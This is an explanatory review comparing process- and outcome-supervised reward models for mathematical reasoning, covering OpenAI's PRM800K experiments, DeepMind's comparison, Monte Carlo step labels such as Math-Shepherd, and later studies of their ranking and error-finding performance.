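This result does not quite fit the explanation that Lightman and colleagues prefer. They argue that an outcome label is least informative on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains a mistake somewhere and the label "incorrect" is expected. The PRM's advantage should then be largest on hard problems and small on easy ones, where most solutions are correct and the label "incorrect" is more informative. Its lead on the easiest fifth of problems suggests that something besides the difficulty of locating mistakes limited the ORM's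 performance, and the training data are a likely cause.

### Recent exams

MATH problems and their solutions circulate online, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. The researchers therefore also tested the reward models on questions from exams published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. These came from the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from two mathematics competitions, AMC 10 and AMC 12. The generator produced 100 solutions to each question.

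| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The number of questions is given as 224 in the paper's text, but the rows of its table add up to 234, which fits the overall percentages. The ORM's chemistry score of 68.9% also looks wrong. It would make the ORM's overall result 63.5% instead of the reported 63.8%, and it repeats the calculus score in the row above. A chemistry score of 70.0%, or 42 of 60 questions, would give the reported total, so 68.9% is probably a copying error. Neither error changes the order of the three methods.

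Lightman and colleagues conclude from the totals that the PRM outperforms both alternatives on fresh questions and can tolerate a modest change in the kind of problem. The ORM's small overall lead over the majority vote comes entirely from the AMC questions. On AP Calculus the ORM scored 11 points, or five questions, below the vote, and it also did worse on AP Chemistry and AP Physics. Across the three AP exams, the vote got 116 of 150 questions right, the ORM about 108, and the PRM 126.

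On the 84 AMC questions, which are the most like MATH, the PRM led the ORM by only about three questions, so nearly all of its advantage came from exams unlike the training data. An ORM can learn any features of a solution that go with right answers on its training problems, and some of those features may be useless on a chemistry exam. Step labels may teach more about what a valid step looks like. This explanation fits the figures, but each AP exam has 60 questions or fewer, and the two reward models were also trained on different solutions.

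### Two different training sets

The researchers warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison. They trained the ORM on 100 solutions to each training problem, sampled uniformly from the generator, which made its training set about ten times larger than the PRM's. They chose the PRM's solutions carefully, over ten rounds. In each round, they had the current PRM rank new solutions, used a program to find those with a wrong final answer, sent the highest-ranked of these to the labellers, and retrained the PRM on the new labels. They call the selected solutions "convincing wrong-answer" solutions because, barring errors in the automatic grading, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

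As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer. If an ORM were trained on them, about six in seven of its examples would be labelled "incorrect", which doesn't reflect the generator's usual output. The PRM avoids this problem because 73% of the individual steps are correct even in this set. The researchers therefore trained the ORM on separate data. They also tried mixing the PRM800K solutions with uniformly sampled ones, but this didn't improve the ORM.

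The ORM had the advantage of a larger training set, but the PRM's training solutions were better selected, and this could matter a good deal when a reward model chooses among 1,860 solutions. The PRM had trained for ten rounds on wrong solutions that earlier versions had rated highly. The ORM had trained on typical solutions, which contain fewer convincing errors, and this may be why its accuracy slipped on the easiest problems as the pool grew. Lightman and colleagues could have found the wrong solutions that the ORM rated highest and added them to its training set, using only an answer key and no labellers. They report no such run, so it is unclear how much of the 5.8-point gap comes from the step labels and how much from training on hard cases.

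The researchers name another difference, which is that the ORM's labels count false positives as correct. Whether this is a flaw in this particular baseline or part of outcome supervision itself depends on how outcome supervision is defined, and they leave the question open.

The PRM also relied on outcome information. The program that chose solutions for labelling needed the answer key, and the labellers could see the correct final answer while they judged the steps. The large-scale experiment therefore compares a reward model trained on outcomes alone with one trained on step labels that outcomes helped to collect. It is good evidence that a developer who can afford 800,000 step labels will get a better ranking model than one who uses the answer key in the usual way. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers ran a second experiment on smaller models, with identical solutions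 for each kind of supervision.

### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Companies are under pressure to deploy their most capable model, so they may not adopt a safety method that lowers performance. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds "at least in the math domain", and both texts say that nobody yet knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

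The researchers measured performance as the share of problems on which the top-ranked solution had the right final answer. Their claim that process supervision is safer rests on their general argument about endorsed reasoning and proxies, and they add that it makes legible reasoning more likely. No result in the large-scale experiment bears directly on these points.

The researchers did not measure trace error, which would have been the natural test. The PRM's choices probably contained fewer wrong steps, because its labels penalised solutions like the one about Tyrion's masks. But in DeepMind's experiment, the PRM's trace error was less than one percentage point lower than the ORM's, so a large difference is far from certain.

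In the experiment, only the reward model learned from the step labels. Nobody trained a generator on the rewards, so the generator wrote the same solutions whichever reward model ranked them, and its reasoning did not become more or less legible. OpenAI's announcement blurs this by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and listing as a benefit that process supervision directly trains the model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Lightman was more careful in his talk. He said it was "possible" that process supervision is an example of a negative alignment tax, and he described training models to write better solutions in the first place as an open question.

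The definition of the tax also leaves out the cost of the step labels. A company choosing between the two methods would count that cost against the safer one, even if its model scores higher.

The result on the easiest problems bears most directly on the safety argument. On those problems, a larger pool of solutions slightly lowered the ORM's accuracy but not the PRM's. Reinforcement learning would test both reward models much harder, and a generator might learn to repeat errors like the miscounted balls. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study but call it a natural next step.

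## OpenAI's controlled experiment with a model in place of human labellers

Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of step labels from that of the hard cases in the large PRM's training set. They trained process and outcome reward models on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, because 200 solutions to each of 12,000 training problems would come to 2.4 million, 32 times as many as people had labelled for the large PRM. The researchers instead used the large PRM to label the solutions and trained much smaller models on its judgements. Gao and colleagues had done something similar in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human preferences.

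### Three labels for each solution

The small models resembled GPT-4 in design, but OpenAI had pretrained them with about 200 times less compute. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. The researchers then labelled every solution in three ways: the large PRM judged its steps, the large PRM judged it as a whole, and a program checked its final answer.

The large PRM outputs probabilities, so Lightman and colleagues counted a step as incorrect if the model gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative. They call this threshold arbitrary, and they set it low because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels. The step labels stop at the first incorrect step, as they did when people labelled the data. A solution counts as correct only if every step passes.

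The table applies these rules to the face-mask solution, the bird solution, and a third solution that is sound but has an unusual second step. The probabilities are invented.

| Solution | Probability that each step is negative | Step labels | Verdict on the whole | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face masks: right answer, false step | 0.03, 0.70, 0.40 | correct, incorrect | incorrect | correct |
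| Bird: wrong answer | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.85 | correct, correct, correct, incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Sound but unusual: right answer | 0.05, 0.25, 0.04 | correct, incorrect | incorrect | correct |

In the third row the labeller is wrong and the final-answer check is right.

### What the two gaps measure

Each reward model chose among 500 solutions per test problem, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The models trained on step labels picked right answers most often at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 training solutions per problem. Models trained on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions came second, noticeably ahead of those trained on final-answer checks. The paper plots the results without giving exact values, but all lie between 25% and 60% of problems solved. All three kinds of model were trained on solutions sampled uniformly from the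 small generator, so the selection of hard cases cannot explain the lead of the models trained on step labels.

The performance gap between models trained on step labels and those trained on whole-solution verdicts measures the value of knowing where the first mistake lies. Both kinds of label come from the same labeller with the same threshold, so they agree on which solutions are correct. They differ only on incorrect solutions, where the step labels also locate the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues write that the models differ only in supervision. This is nearly true, although their appendices describe one pass through the data for ORMs and two for PRMs.

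Some of this gap may come from the large PRM's labelling mistakes, which do more damage to a verdict on the whole solution than to step labels. If the PRM wrongly failed 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would reject about 18% of sound ten-step solutions. A model trained on verdicts would receive only the wrong verdict for each of these solutions, while a model trained on step labels would still receive correct labels for the steps before the mislabelled one.

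Outcome labels may still contain enough information to learn from, despite the gap. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can turn solutions labelled only with a total reward into solutions with a reward for each step, with an added error that grows as the data cover the possible steps less well. Two hundred solutions from a weak generator may cover them poorly, so the theorem is compatible with a persistent gap in this experiment and a smaller one elsewhere. The form of the reward model also affects how much it learns from outcome labels. OpenAI's small models score a solution without writing anything down, and Fan and colleagues found that outcome labels improve step judgement much more when a model writes out its checking.

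The second gap, between the large PRM's labels and final-answer checks, is harder to interpret. Lightman and colleagues attribute it to false positives, which the large PRM can reject and an answer key cannot. But the large PRM also rejects some sound solutions and accepts some wrong ones, such as the solution that miscounted the exchanges of balls. The gap is therefore the benefit of removing false positives minus the harm from the large PRM's errors, and it might well have been wider with a perfect labeller.

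### The dispute over the outcome baseline

The size of process supervision's lead depends on which outcome labels are the fair comparison. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large PRM's verdicts but encourage readers to draw their own conclusions. They accept that final-answer checking is more explicitly outcome-based, but they think MATH exaggerates its main weakness, false positives. In a domain with fewer false positives, final-answer labels would look more like the large PRM's verdicts.

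Uesato and colleagues, however, say that wrong steps in mathematics are unlikely to lead to the right answer. Both claims can be true, because lucky answers can be rare and still make up a large share of the solutions marked correct on a hard problem. If 1 in 100 unsound solutions reaches the right answer by luck, false positives make up about 1 in 400 of the solutions marked correct on an easy problem where 80% of all solutions are sound, but a third on a hard problem where only 2% are sound. MATH has many hard problems and short answers, so an ORM trained on final-answer checks could learn from a good deal of bad reasoning marked "correct".

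Final-answer checks are a reasonable baseline because people use them in practice. OpenAI trained its large ORM on them, so the large-scale comparison uses the baseline it considers less relevant, and the 5.8-point gap includes the effect of false positives. The large PRM's verdicts are also an odd kind of outcome label, since they depend on some 800,000 human step labels, and a developer who has such a labeller can also use it to label steps.

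The right comparison for step labels depends on whether the problem has an answer key. Without one, as with a proof, somebody has to read the solution, and Lightman and colleagues argue that deciding whether it is correct then amounts to looking for its first mistake. Marking where that mistake occurs takes little extra work, so step labels should be compared with verdicts on whole solutions, which they outperform. With an answer key, the alternative is to check final answers, which takes almost no work. Comparing the two methods on equal numbers of solutions then leaves out the main advantage of final-answer checks, because the developer could check a hundred more solutions for each one that a person labels.

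The authors' choice makes their claim harder to establish, since step labels beat the stronger baseline by a smaller margin. A developer can also use both kinds of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains its reward model on PRM800K's step labels and on outcome labels, with three outcome-labelled examples for every step-labelled one.

### A labeller that is itself a PRM

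The small PRMs learned to judge steps from the output of the large PRM, which had already learned to do so. This is close to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Step labels pass on more of the large PRM's knowledge than a single verdict on the whole solution does, and final-answer checks pass on none of it. Part of the advantage of step labels over final-answer checks may therefore come from having a stronger model as teacher. This is a further reason to prefer the large PRM's verdicts as the baseline when comparing step labels with whole-solution labels.

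A network's labels are probably also easier to learn than human ones. The large PRM gives the same solution the same labels every time, and those labels can depend only on features that a network can detect. Human labellers disagree with each other and make slips that no model could predict, so the same number of human step labels might have produced a smaller gain.

The researchers tested the small models against final answers, which do not depend on the large PRM. This rules out the most damaging possibility, that the small PRMs scored well only because they matched the large one's judgements. If the step labels had been unrelated to the truth, the small PRMs would not have found more right answers. The large-scale experiment also supports the result, because the researchers trained that PRM directly on human labels and it still beat the ORM.

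But OpenAI tested its small reward models only on the final answers of the solutions they chose. Those results can't show that human labels would have given the same margin, or that the solutions the small PRMs chose were free of wrong steps. Tests of final answers and tests of step judgement can also rank reward models differently. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 64.9% when it chose among eight solutions, slightly below the 65.9% of a PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests step judgement, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 and the other scored 40.1.

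### Choosing which solutions to label

Lightman and colleagues also used the large PRM to test active learning, in which a model helps choose which examples get labelled. They had used active learning throughout the human data collection and could not afford to repeat the collection without it for comparison.

In the small-scale test, OpenAI first trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions kept for each problem, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the selector rated highest. The other 20% were the highest-rated of the remaining solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong, which kept the dataset from consisting almost entirely of wrong answers. The large PRM then labelled the selected solutions.

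The researchers estimate that active learning made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling, so that roughly 40 chosen solutions are as useful as 100 random ones. This is a rough average, because they got it by comparing the slopes of two lines fitted on a logarithmic scale. A constant gain in efficiency would make those lines parallel, so their different slopes imply that the gain changes with the amount of data. The largest active-learning run, with 200 solutions per problem, also fell slightly below the trend. The researchers suggest that 200 is too large a share of a pool of 1,000 for the method to be very selective.

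They then tried to retrain the selector on the new labels between rounds. The process became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. During the human data collection, however, they had retrained the large PRM between all ten rounds. The small-scale results thus support their choice of convincing wrong answers, but not the retraining. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for this.

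Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, later got a selector to work while it was still learning. Their PRM has many output heads on one shared network. A large reasoning model labels a solution if the heads' predictions disagree or have low confidence at any step up to the first predicted mistake. The PRM trains on those labels before it processes the next batch. It matched the ProcessBench score of a PRM trained on all 100,000 solutions while using half the labels. So a selector can change during training without the instability that OpenAI ran into, at least when it selects uncertain solutions instead of convincing wrong ones. Duan and colleagues compared their method with random selection and not with a fixed selector, so their results don't show how much retraining the selector helped.

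OpenAI applied active learning only to PRMs, so the 2.6-fold gain does not measure how much an ORM would benefit from training on convincing wrong answers.

### Does the amount of data explain DeepMind's result?

DeepMind had found little difference in final-answer error between process and outcome supervision, but OpenAI found a clear one. Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the number of step labels. They doubt that OpenAI's stronger model explains it, because their small models also benefited from step labels. In their plot, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and they think DeepMind's result is an example of this.

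DeepMind's PRM did about as well as its ORM with labels for far fewer solutions, but it started from the trained ORM, so the experiment never tested a small amount of process supervision alone. DeepMind's PRM also had fewer labelled solutions per problem than any training set in OpenAI's plot. Its 1,560 solutions averaged about one for every five of DeepMind's 7,118 training problems, while OpenAI's smallest training set had one per problem.

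The explanation also does not cover DeepMind's main conclusion. That conclusion came from comparing two generators without a reward model, so a curve showing how reward models improve with more labels does not apply to it.

Lightman and colleagues describe DeepMind as finding that process supervision "achieved those results with less data", but DeepMind's abstract says that outcome supervision reached similar error rates "with less label supervision". Uesato and colleagues were comparing generators by the length of the human labels, whereas Lightman and colleagues were presumably referring to the reward models. However, DeepMind's PRM used more data in total than the ORM it started from. Lightman and colleagues' summary of DeepMind's finding is misleading, and it remains in the version they published at a conference in 2024.

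The difficulty of the problems could explain the conflict equally well. DeepMind's ORM already agreed with most human step labels on grade-school problems, so a PRM could add little. A PRM should help more on competition problems, since Havrilla and colleagues found ORMs worse at judging steps on harder tasks. OpenAI's small-scale experiment varied the number of labels but used only MATH, so it can't separate the two explanations. Training a PRM on several hundred thousand step labels for GSM8K could help separate them, because if it still only tied with an ORM, the number of labels would not explain the conflict.

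## Later tests of reward models that rank finished solutions

Few research groups could repeat OpenAI's experiment, because few could pay people for 800,000 step labels. Most groups that compared reward models after 2023 either reused OpenAI's PRM800K labels or generated labels with a program. Their results therefore depend on the source of the step labels as well as on whether a reward model was trained on them.

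The best-known automatic method is Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2023. They had a language model finish each solution several times from every step, and they computed the step's label from the final answers. Their PRM beat an ORM at ranking finished solutions, so OpenAI's result seemed to hold without human step labels, though whether it did depends on what the automatic labels measure.

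### How Monte Carlo step labels work

Take the problem about Tyrion's face masks, whose answer is 12. The first line of the solution correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day. To label this line, a program gives the problem and the line to a language model, called the completer, which writes eight continuations. Suppose five of them end in 12 and three stop at 6. The soft label is the share that succeeded, 5/8 or 0.625. The hard label is "correct", because at least one continuation reached the right answer. In symbols, with *K* continuations, final answers *aₖ* and reference answer *a\**:

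$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \text{hard} = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

The second line of that solution has the nonsense about "2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. After that, the completer only has to restate the 12, so all eight continuations would probably succeed and the soft label would be 1. The false line would then have a higher label than the true line before it, because the label measures how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point.

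Hard labels can also be wrong by chance. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step only one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the step is marked as an error even if it is correct. The other 57% of the time, at least one continuation succeeds, and the step passes even if it is wrong. Adding continuations cannot distinguish a correct step from a wrong one with the same success rate.

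The hard rule requires only one success in eight to count a step as correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and their PRMs got worse at both ranking solutions and finding errors as the threshold rose. Soft labels did about as well as hard ones on raw data, but clearly worse once the researchers had filtered out unreliable labels. They suggest that a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the difference between right and wrong.

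Monte Carlo labels replace human work with computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra generations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that collecting such labels takes 38.8 times the computation needed to train an ORM.

### Are these labels process supervision?

Monte Carlo labeling gives each step its own label, as process supervision does. But every label comes from comparing final answers with an answer key, without anyone reading the step, so all the information in the labels comes from outcomes.

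Such a PRM is close to an ORM, whose best score for an unfinished solution is the share of solutions with that beginning that succeed. The derivation in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* starts from the training loss. Suppose that *n* solutions in an ORM's training data share the same opening steps, and that *m* of them reach the right answer. The ORM must give all *n* the same score *v* at that point, because it has seen the same text. Its squared error there is

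$$m(1-v)^2 + (n-m)v^2,$$

which is smallest at *v* = *m*/*n*. The soft Monte Carlo label estimates the same share whenever the generator and the completer are the same model.

The labels differ in how noisy they are. Most openings occur only once in an ORM's training data, so the only evidence about them is a single 0 or 1. At a true success rate of 0.625, one such label has a standard deviation of 0.48, while an average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.17. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore has the same target as the ORM but less noisy labels. If it ranks solutions better, the improvement shows the value of more outcome information at each step, not the value of judging steps.

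Hard labels differ somewhat in that they record whether the completer can still reach the right answer at all. This is closer to correctness if the completer can finish from any sound step and never repairs a bad one, but real completers meet neither condition. Lightman and colleagues also based their safety argument on rewarding reasoning that people have endorsed, and no person endorses the steps that Monte Carlo labels mark as correct. Math-Shepherd's success is better read as evidence for detailed outcome supervision than as a replication of OpenAI's result.

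### Outcome labels against step labels on simple tasks

The OVM researchers also trained PRMs on real step labels and compared them with ORMs. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and the Game of 24, in which the solver must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same 100 solutions to each training problem. GPT-4 labelled the steps for GSM8K, and a rule-based program labelled those for the Game of 24. An appendix gives the results for ranking finished solutions, averaged over three runs.

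| Task | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20 | 53.3% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| GSM8K | 100 | 57.4% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Game of 24 | 20 | 10.3% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Game of 24 | 100 | 11.7% | 95.3% | 93.3% |

On GSM8K the PRM led by about one point with 20 solutions and trailed by about one point with 100. Lightman and colleagues attributed DeepMind's near-tie on GSM8K, which conflicts with OpenAI's result, to DeepMind's small number of step labels. The OVM researchers had about 3.4 million step labels for GSM8K, more than four times as many as PRM800K contains, and still found a near-tie. This favours the other explanation for the conflict, that grade-school problems are too easy for step labels to add much.

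Errors in GPT-4's labels may have limited the PRM's performance. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with each of three human annotators 86% or 87% of the time, slightly less than the 88% to 91% of the time that the annotators agreed with each other. Collecting the step labels by hand would have taken 2.6 million separate judgements, while the ORM needed 7,473 reference answers.

In the Game of 24, the ORM beat the PRM by accepting what the researchers call shortcuts, which are solutions that contain a wrong intermediate step but end in a valid equation. The PRM marked these solutions down. The ORM's five-point lead with 20 solutions is about as large as the variation between runs, but its two-point lead with 100 solutions is larger than the corresponding variation. How much the shortcuts matter depends on the task. In the Game of 24, anyone can check that the final equation uses each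 of the four numbers once and equals 24, so a wrong step does no harm to a user who wants only the equation. It would matter in a tutoring program or a proof.

The difference was far larger when the reward model chose among unfinished solutions, keeping the most promising ones after each step. With 100 candidates per step and only one kept, search guided by the PRM solved 4.7% of the Game of 24 problems, while search guided by the outcome-trained model solved 84.3%. In this game, a legal sum such as 3 + 5 = 8 is always correct but may leave numbers that cannot make 24. Labels for "correct" and labels for "correct and useful" agreed on 56.9% of steps in the Game of 24 and 98.6% in GSM8K. Accordingly, the two kinds of model guided the search about equally well on GSM8K.

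### Step scores without step labels

If an ORM already learns the prospects of each opening, a developer may be able to read step scores directly from it. Yuan and colleagues found a way to do this. They trained a language model on outcome labels and defined its reward for a solution *y* as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here *π_θ(y)* is the probability the trained model gives to the solution, *π_ref(y)* is the probability the original model gives to it, and *β* is a constant. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the reward is also a sum and can be split at the end of every step. Training fits the whole sum to the outcome label, and each step's share is used as that step's score.

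They prove that the running total after a step lies between the soft and the hard Monte Carlo values. Suppose that a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, and that continuations from a step succeed five times in eight. The total is then

$$\beta \log\left(0.625\, e^{1/\beta} + 0.375\right)$$

This approaches 0.625 as *β* becomes very large and 1 as it becomes very small. The researchers set *β* to 0.05, which gives about 0.98, so in this example their method behaves much like a hard label.

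Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. They tested it on the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used, where it chose among 64 solutions from each of three generators. It outperformed their own version of Math-Shepherd with a fraction of the compute. Adding Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo step labels to its training brought no further gain, which surprised them. One possible explanation is that these labels contain little information that outcome labels lack. The experiment did not test whether human step labels would have helped.

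*FreePRM* (2025) uses a cruder method. It labels every step of a solution correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if the answer is wrong, then lets the model put part of its probability in a "buffer" when a label is doubtful. The resulting PRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, against 28.9 for what the paper calls a fully supervised baseline. A PRM that the Qwen researchers trained on Math-Shepherd's data also scored 28.9, so the baseline's labels were probably Monte Carlo labels. The Qwen researchers' PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5.

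### Good at ranking, bad at finding errors

The Qwen researchers made the most detailed comparison of label sources. They trained four PRMs from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Two used Monte Carlo labels, one on Math-Shepherd's data and the other on the researchers' own. The third used the researchers' data with labels from a larger language model that judged each step. The fourth used the human labels in PRM800K. Each PRM then chose, from eight solutions to each test problem, the one with the highest product of step scores. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions with the right final answer.

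| Source of step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | College Math | GaoKao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | MMLU STEM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 47.7 | 71.4 | 41.6 | 36.8 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 48.2 | 71.4 | 43.6 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 47.7 | 71.2 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 71.9 | 65.3 |
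| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 96.9 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 44.0 | 37.1 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| No reward model (majority vote) | – | 96.7 | 87.1 | 47.8 | 72.5 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 73.8 | 66.2 |

The same four PRMs were also tested on ProcessBench, for which people had marked the first error, if any, in each solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which a model locates the first error and the share of sound solutions it accepts. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the PRM trained with Monte Carlo labels on Qwen data located the first error in 12.1% of faulty solutions and accepted 54.4% of sound ones, for an F1 of 19.8.

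| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen data) | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The researchers conclude that training on human labels gave the best results for finding errors and the worst for ranking solutions, while Monte Carlo labels gave the best ranking and the worst error finding. This holds only if we exclude the Math-Shepherd row, which is last in both tables. In ranking, Monte Carlo labels on Qwen data led human labels by only one point on average, and more than two-thirds of that lead came from one dataset, Minerva Math. The differences in error finding, measured on ProcessBench, are much larger,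 up to 31 points on a single dataset. None of the four PRMs ranked solutions well enough to beat a majority vote on average.

The models' training data differed in more than the labels. PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, while the Qwen data contains Qwen models' solutions to a much wider range of problems. The PRMs also had to rank solutions from a Qwen model, so those trained on Qwen data had an advantage unrelated to how the steps were labelled.

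The fairest comparison in the tables is between the two PRMs trained on the same 860,000 solutions. The one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 0.6 points higher at ranking than the one trained on the judge's labels, but 6.4 points lower at finding errors. The reversal still appears here, but it is weaker. The ranking rule may have understated the reversal, since the researchers found that multiplying step scores works well for PRMs trained on judged steps, while Monte Carlo PRMs rank better by the score after the last step.

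Their explanation starts with the grading of best-of-N, in which a program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning counts as a success. Suppose that two of eight solutions have the right answer but contain a flawed step, and that one of the other six is well argued except for a subtle slip at the end. A strict PRM gives the two flawed solutions low scores and may choose the well-argued one, which has the wrong answer, whereas a lenient PRM chooses one of the two and is marked correct. Best-of-N therefore rewards PRMs for being lenient towards the flawed solutions that process supervision is meant to catch.

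Monte Carlo labels produce this leniency because they mark a false step as good when it leads to the right answer, as in the face-mask example. The researchers tested for it on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right final answer but contain a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in about 174, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in about 19. These totals are calculated from the percentages for each dataset.

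They also checked which step in each solution publicly released PRMs scored lowest. Four of these PRMs, including the original Math-Shepherd model and two built with Yuan and colleagues' method, scored the final step lowest in more than 40% of solutions. When step scores are multiplied, the lowest score has the most influence, so these PRMs were often ranking solutions by their final answers, as an ORM does. The researchers attribute this to developing PRMs to do well at best-of-N.

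The explanation fits the evidence, although none of these tests separates leniency from the advantage of familiar training solutions. A developer also doesn't have to choose between ranking and error finding. The Qwen researchers later kept only solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the first error. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, this filter kept about 40%. They then trained another 7-billion-parameter PRM on a larger set filtered in the same way. It averaged 67.6% at ranking, above the majority vote, and 73.5 on ProcessBench, beating all four earlier PRMs on both tests.

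### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

The judge in that filter was a model with 72 billion parameters, so some of the improvement came from the judge's ability to check mathematics. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked how far Monte Carlo labels can improve without such help. They first measured the noise in the labels by comparing them with the human annotations in ProcessBench. Some labels place the first error too early, mostly on problems the completer rarely solves, because it fails even from a correct beginning. Others place it too late, because the completer repairs the first mistake and fails only after several more. With a strong completer, these late labels occur mostly on problems it usually solves.

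Their remedy uses the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which they call its self-confidence. They train only on problems where this rate is high. The true first error often lies slightly before the apparent one, so they replace the hard labels on the two steps before the apparent error with soft ones. They also divide each soft label by the success rate, capping the result at 1. If five of eight continuations from a step succeed, its soft label is 0.625. A success rate of 75% raises the label to 0.83. With a success rate of 50%, the label becomes 1, because the step has not lowered the completer's chances of solving the problem.

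With 197,000 samples labelled in this way, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. When used to choose among eight solutions, it averaged 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for the PRM trained on human labels and 68.7% for majority vote. Ding and colleagues conclude that cleaned synthetic labels can surpass human ones. However, the gain on ProcessBench came from GSM8K and MATH. On the two sets of olympiad problems, the new PRM located more errors but accepted only about half of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 86% or 87%.

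The two teams' tests also show that small differences in ranking performance can depend on how a test is run. Both teams tested the second version of EurusPRM, a publicly released PRM built with Yuan and colleagues' method. On the four datasets that the tests share, it scored three points below the majority vote in the Qwen researchers' test and half a point above it in Ding and colleagues' test. The Qwen researchers multiplied the step scores to rate each solution, while Ding and colleagues used the lowest step score. Each team also sampled its own solutions, but the different scoring rules probably explain much of the change, which is larger than any gap between label sources in the ranking table.

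*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. With eight continuations and the hard rule, the Monte Carlo labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven Qwen models wrote the continuations. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

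Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful continuation and discard it if it succeeded by correcting the step in question. This raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a PRM on the filtered labels, used it to score its own training data, replaced labels that differed sharply from its scores, and trained again. The table shows the effect of each stage on a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The ranking test used eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Majority voting on these solutions averaged 75.8%.

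| Labels | ProcessBench | Right answers at best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removal of self-corrected continuations | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Here the two abilities improved together, unlike in the Qwen researchers' comparison. All three PRMs learned from the same solutions, which suggests that differences in training data, as well as leniency, caused the earlier conflict. The plain Monte Carlo PRM scored below 72.7%, the generator's score with a single solution in which it always chose the most likely next token. Even after all the repairs, the best PRM only matched the majority vote.

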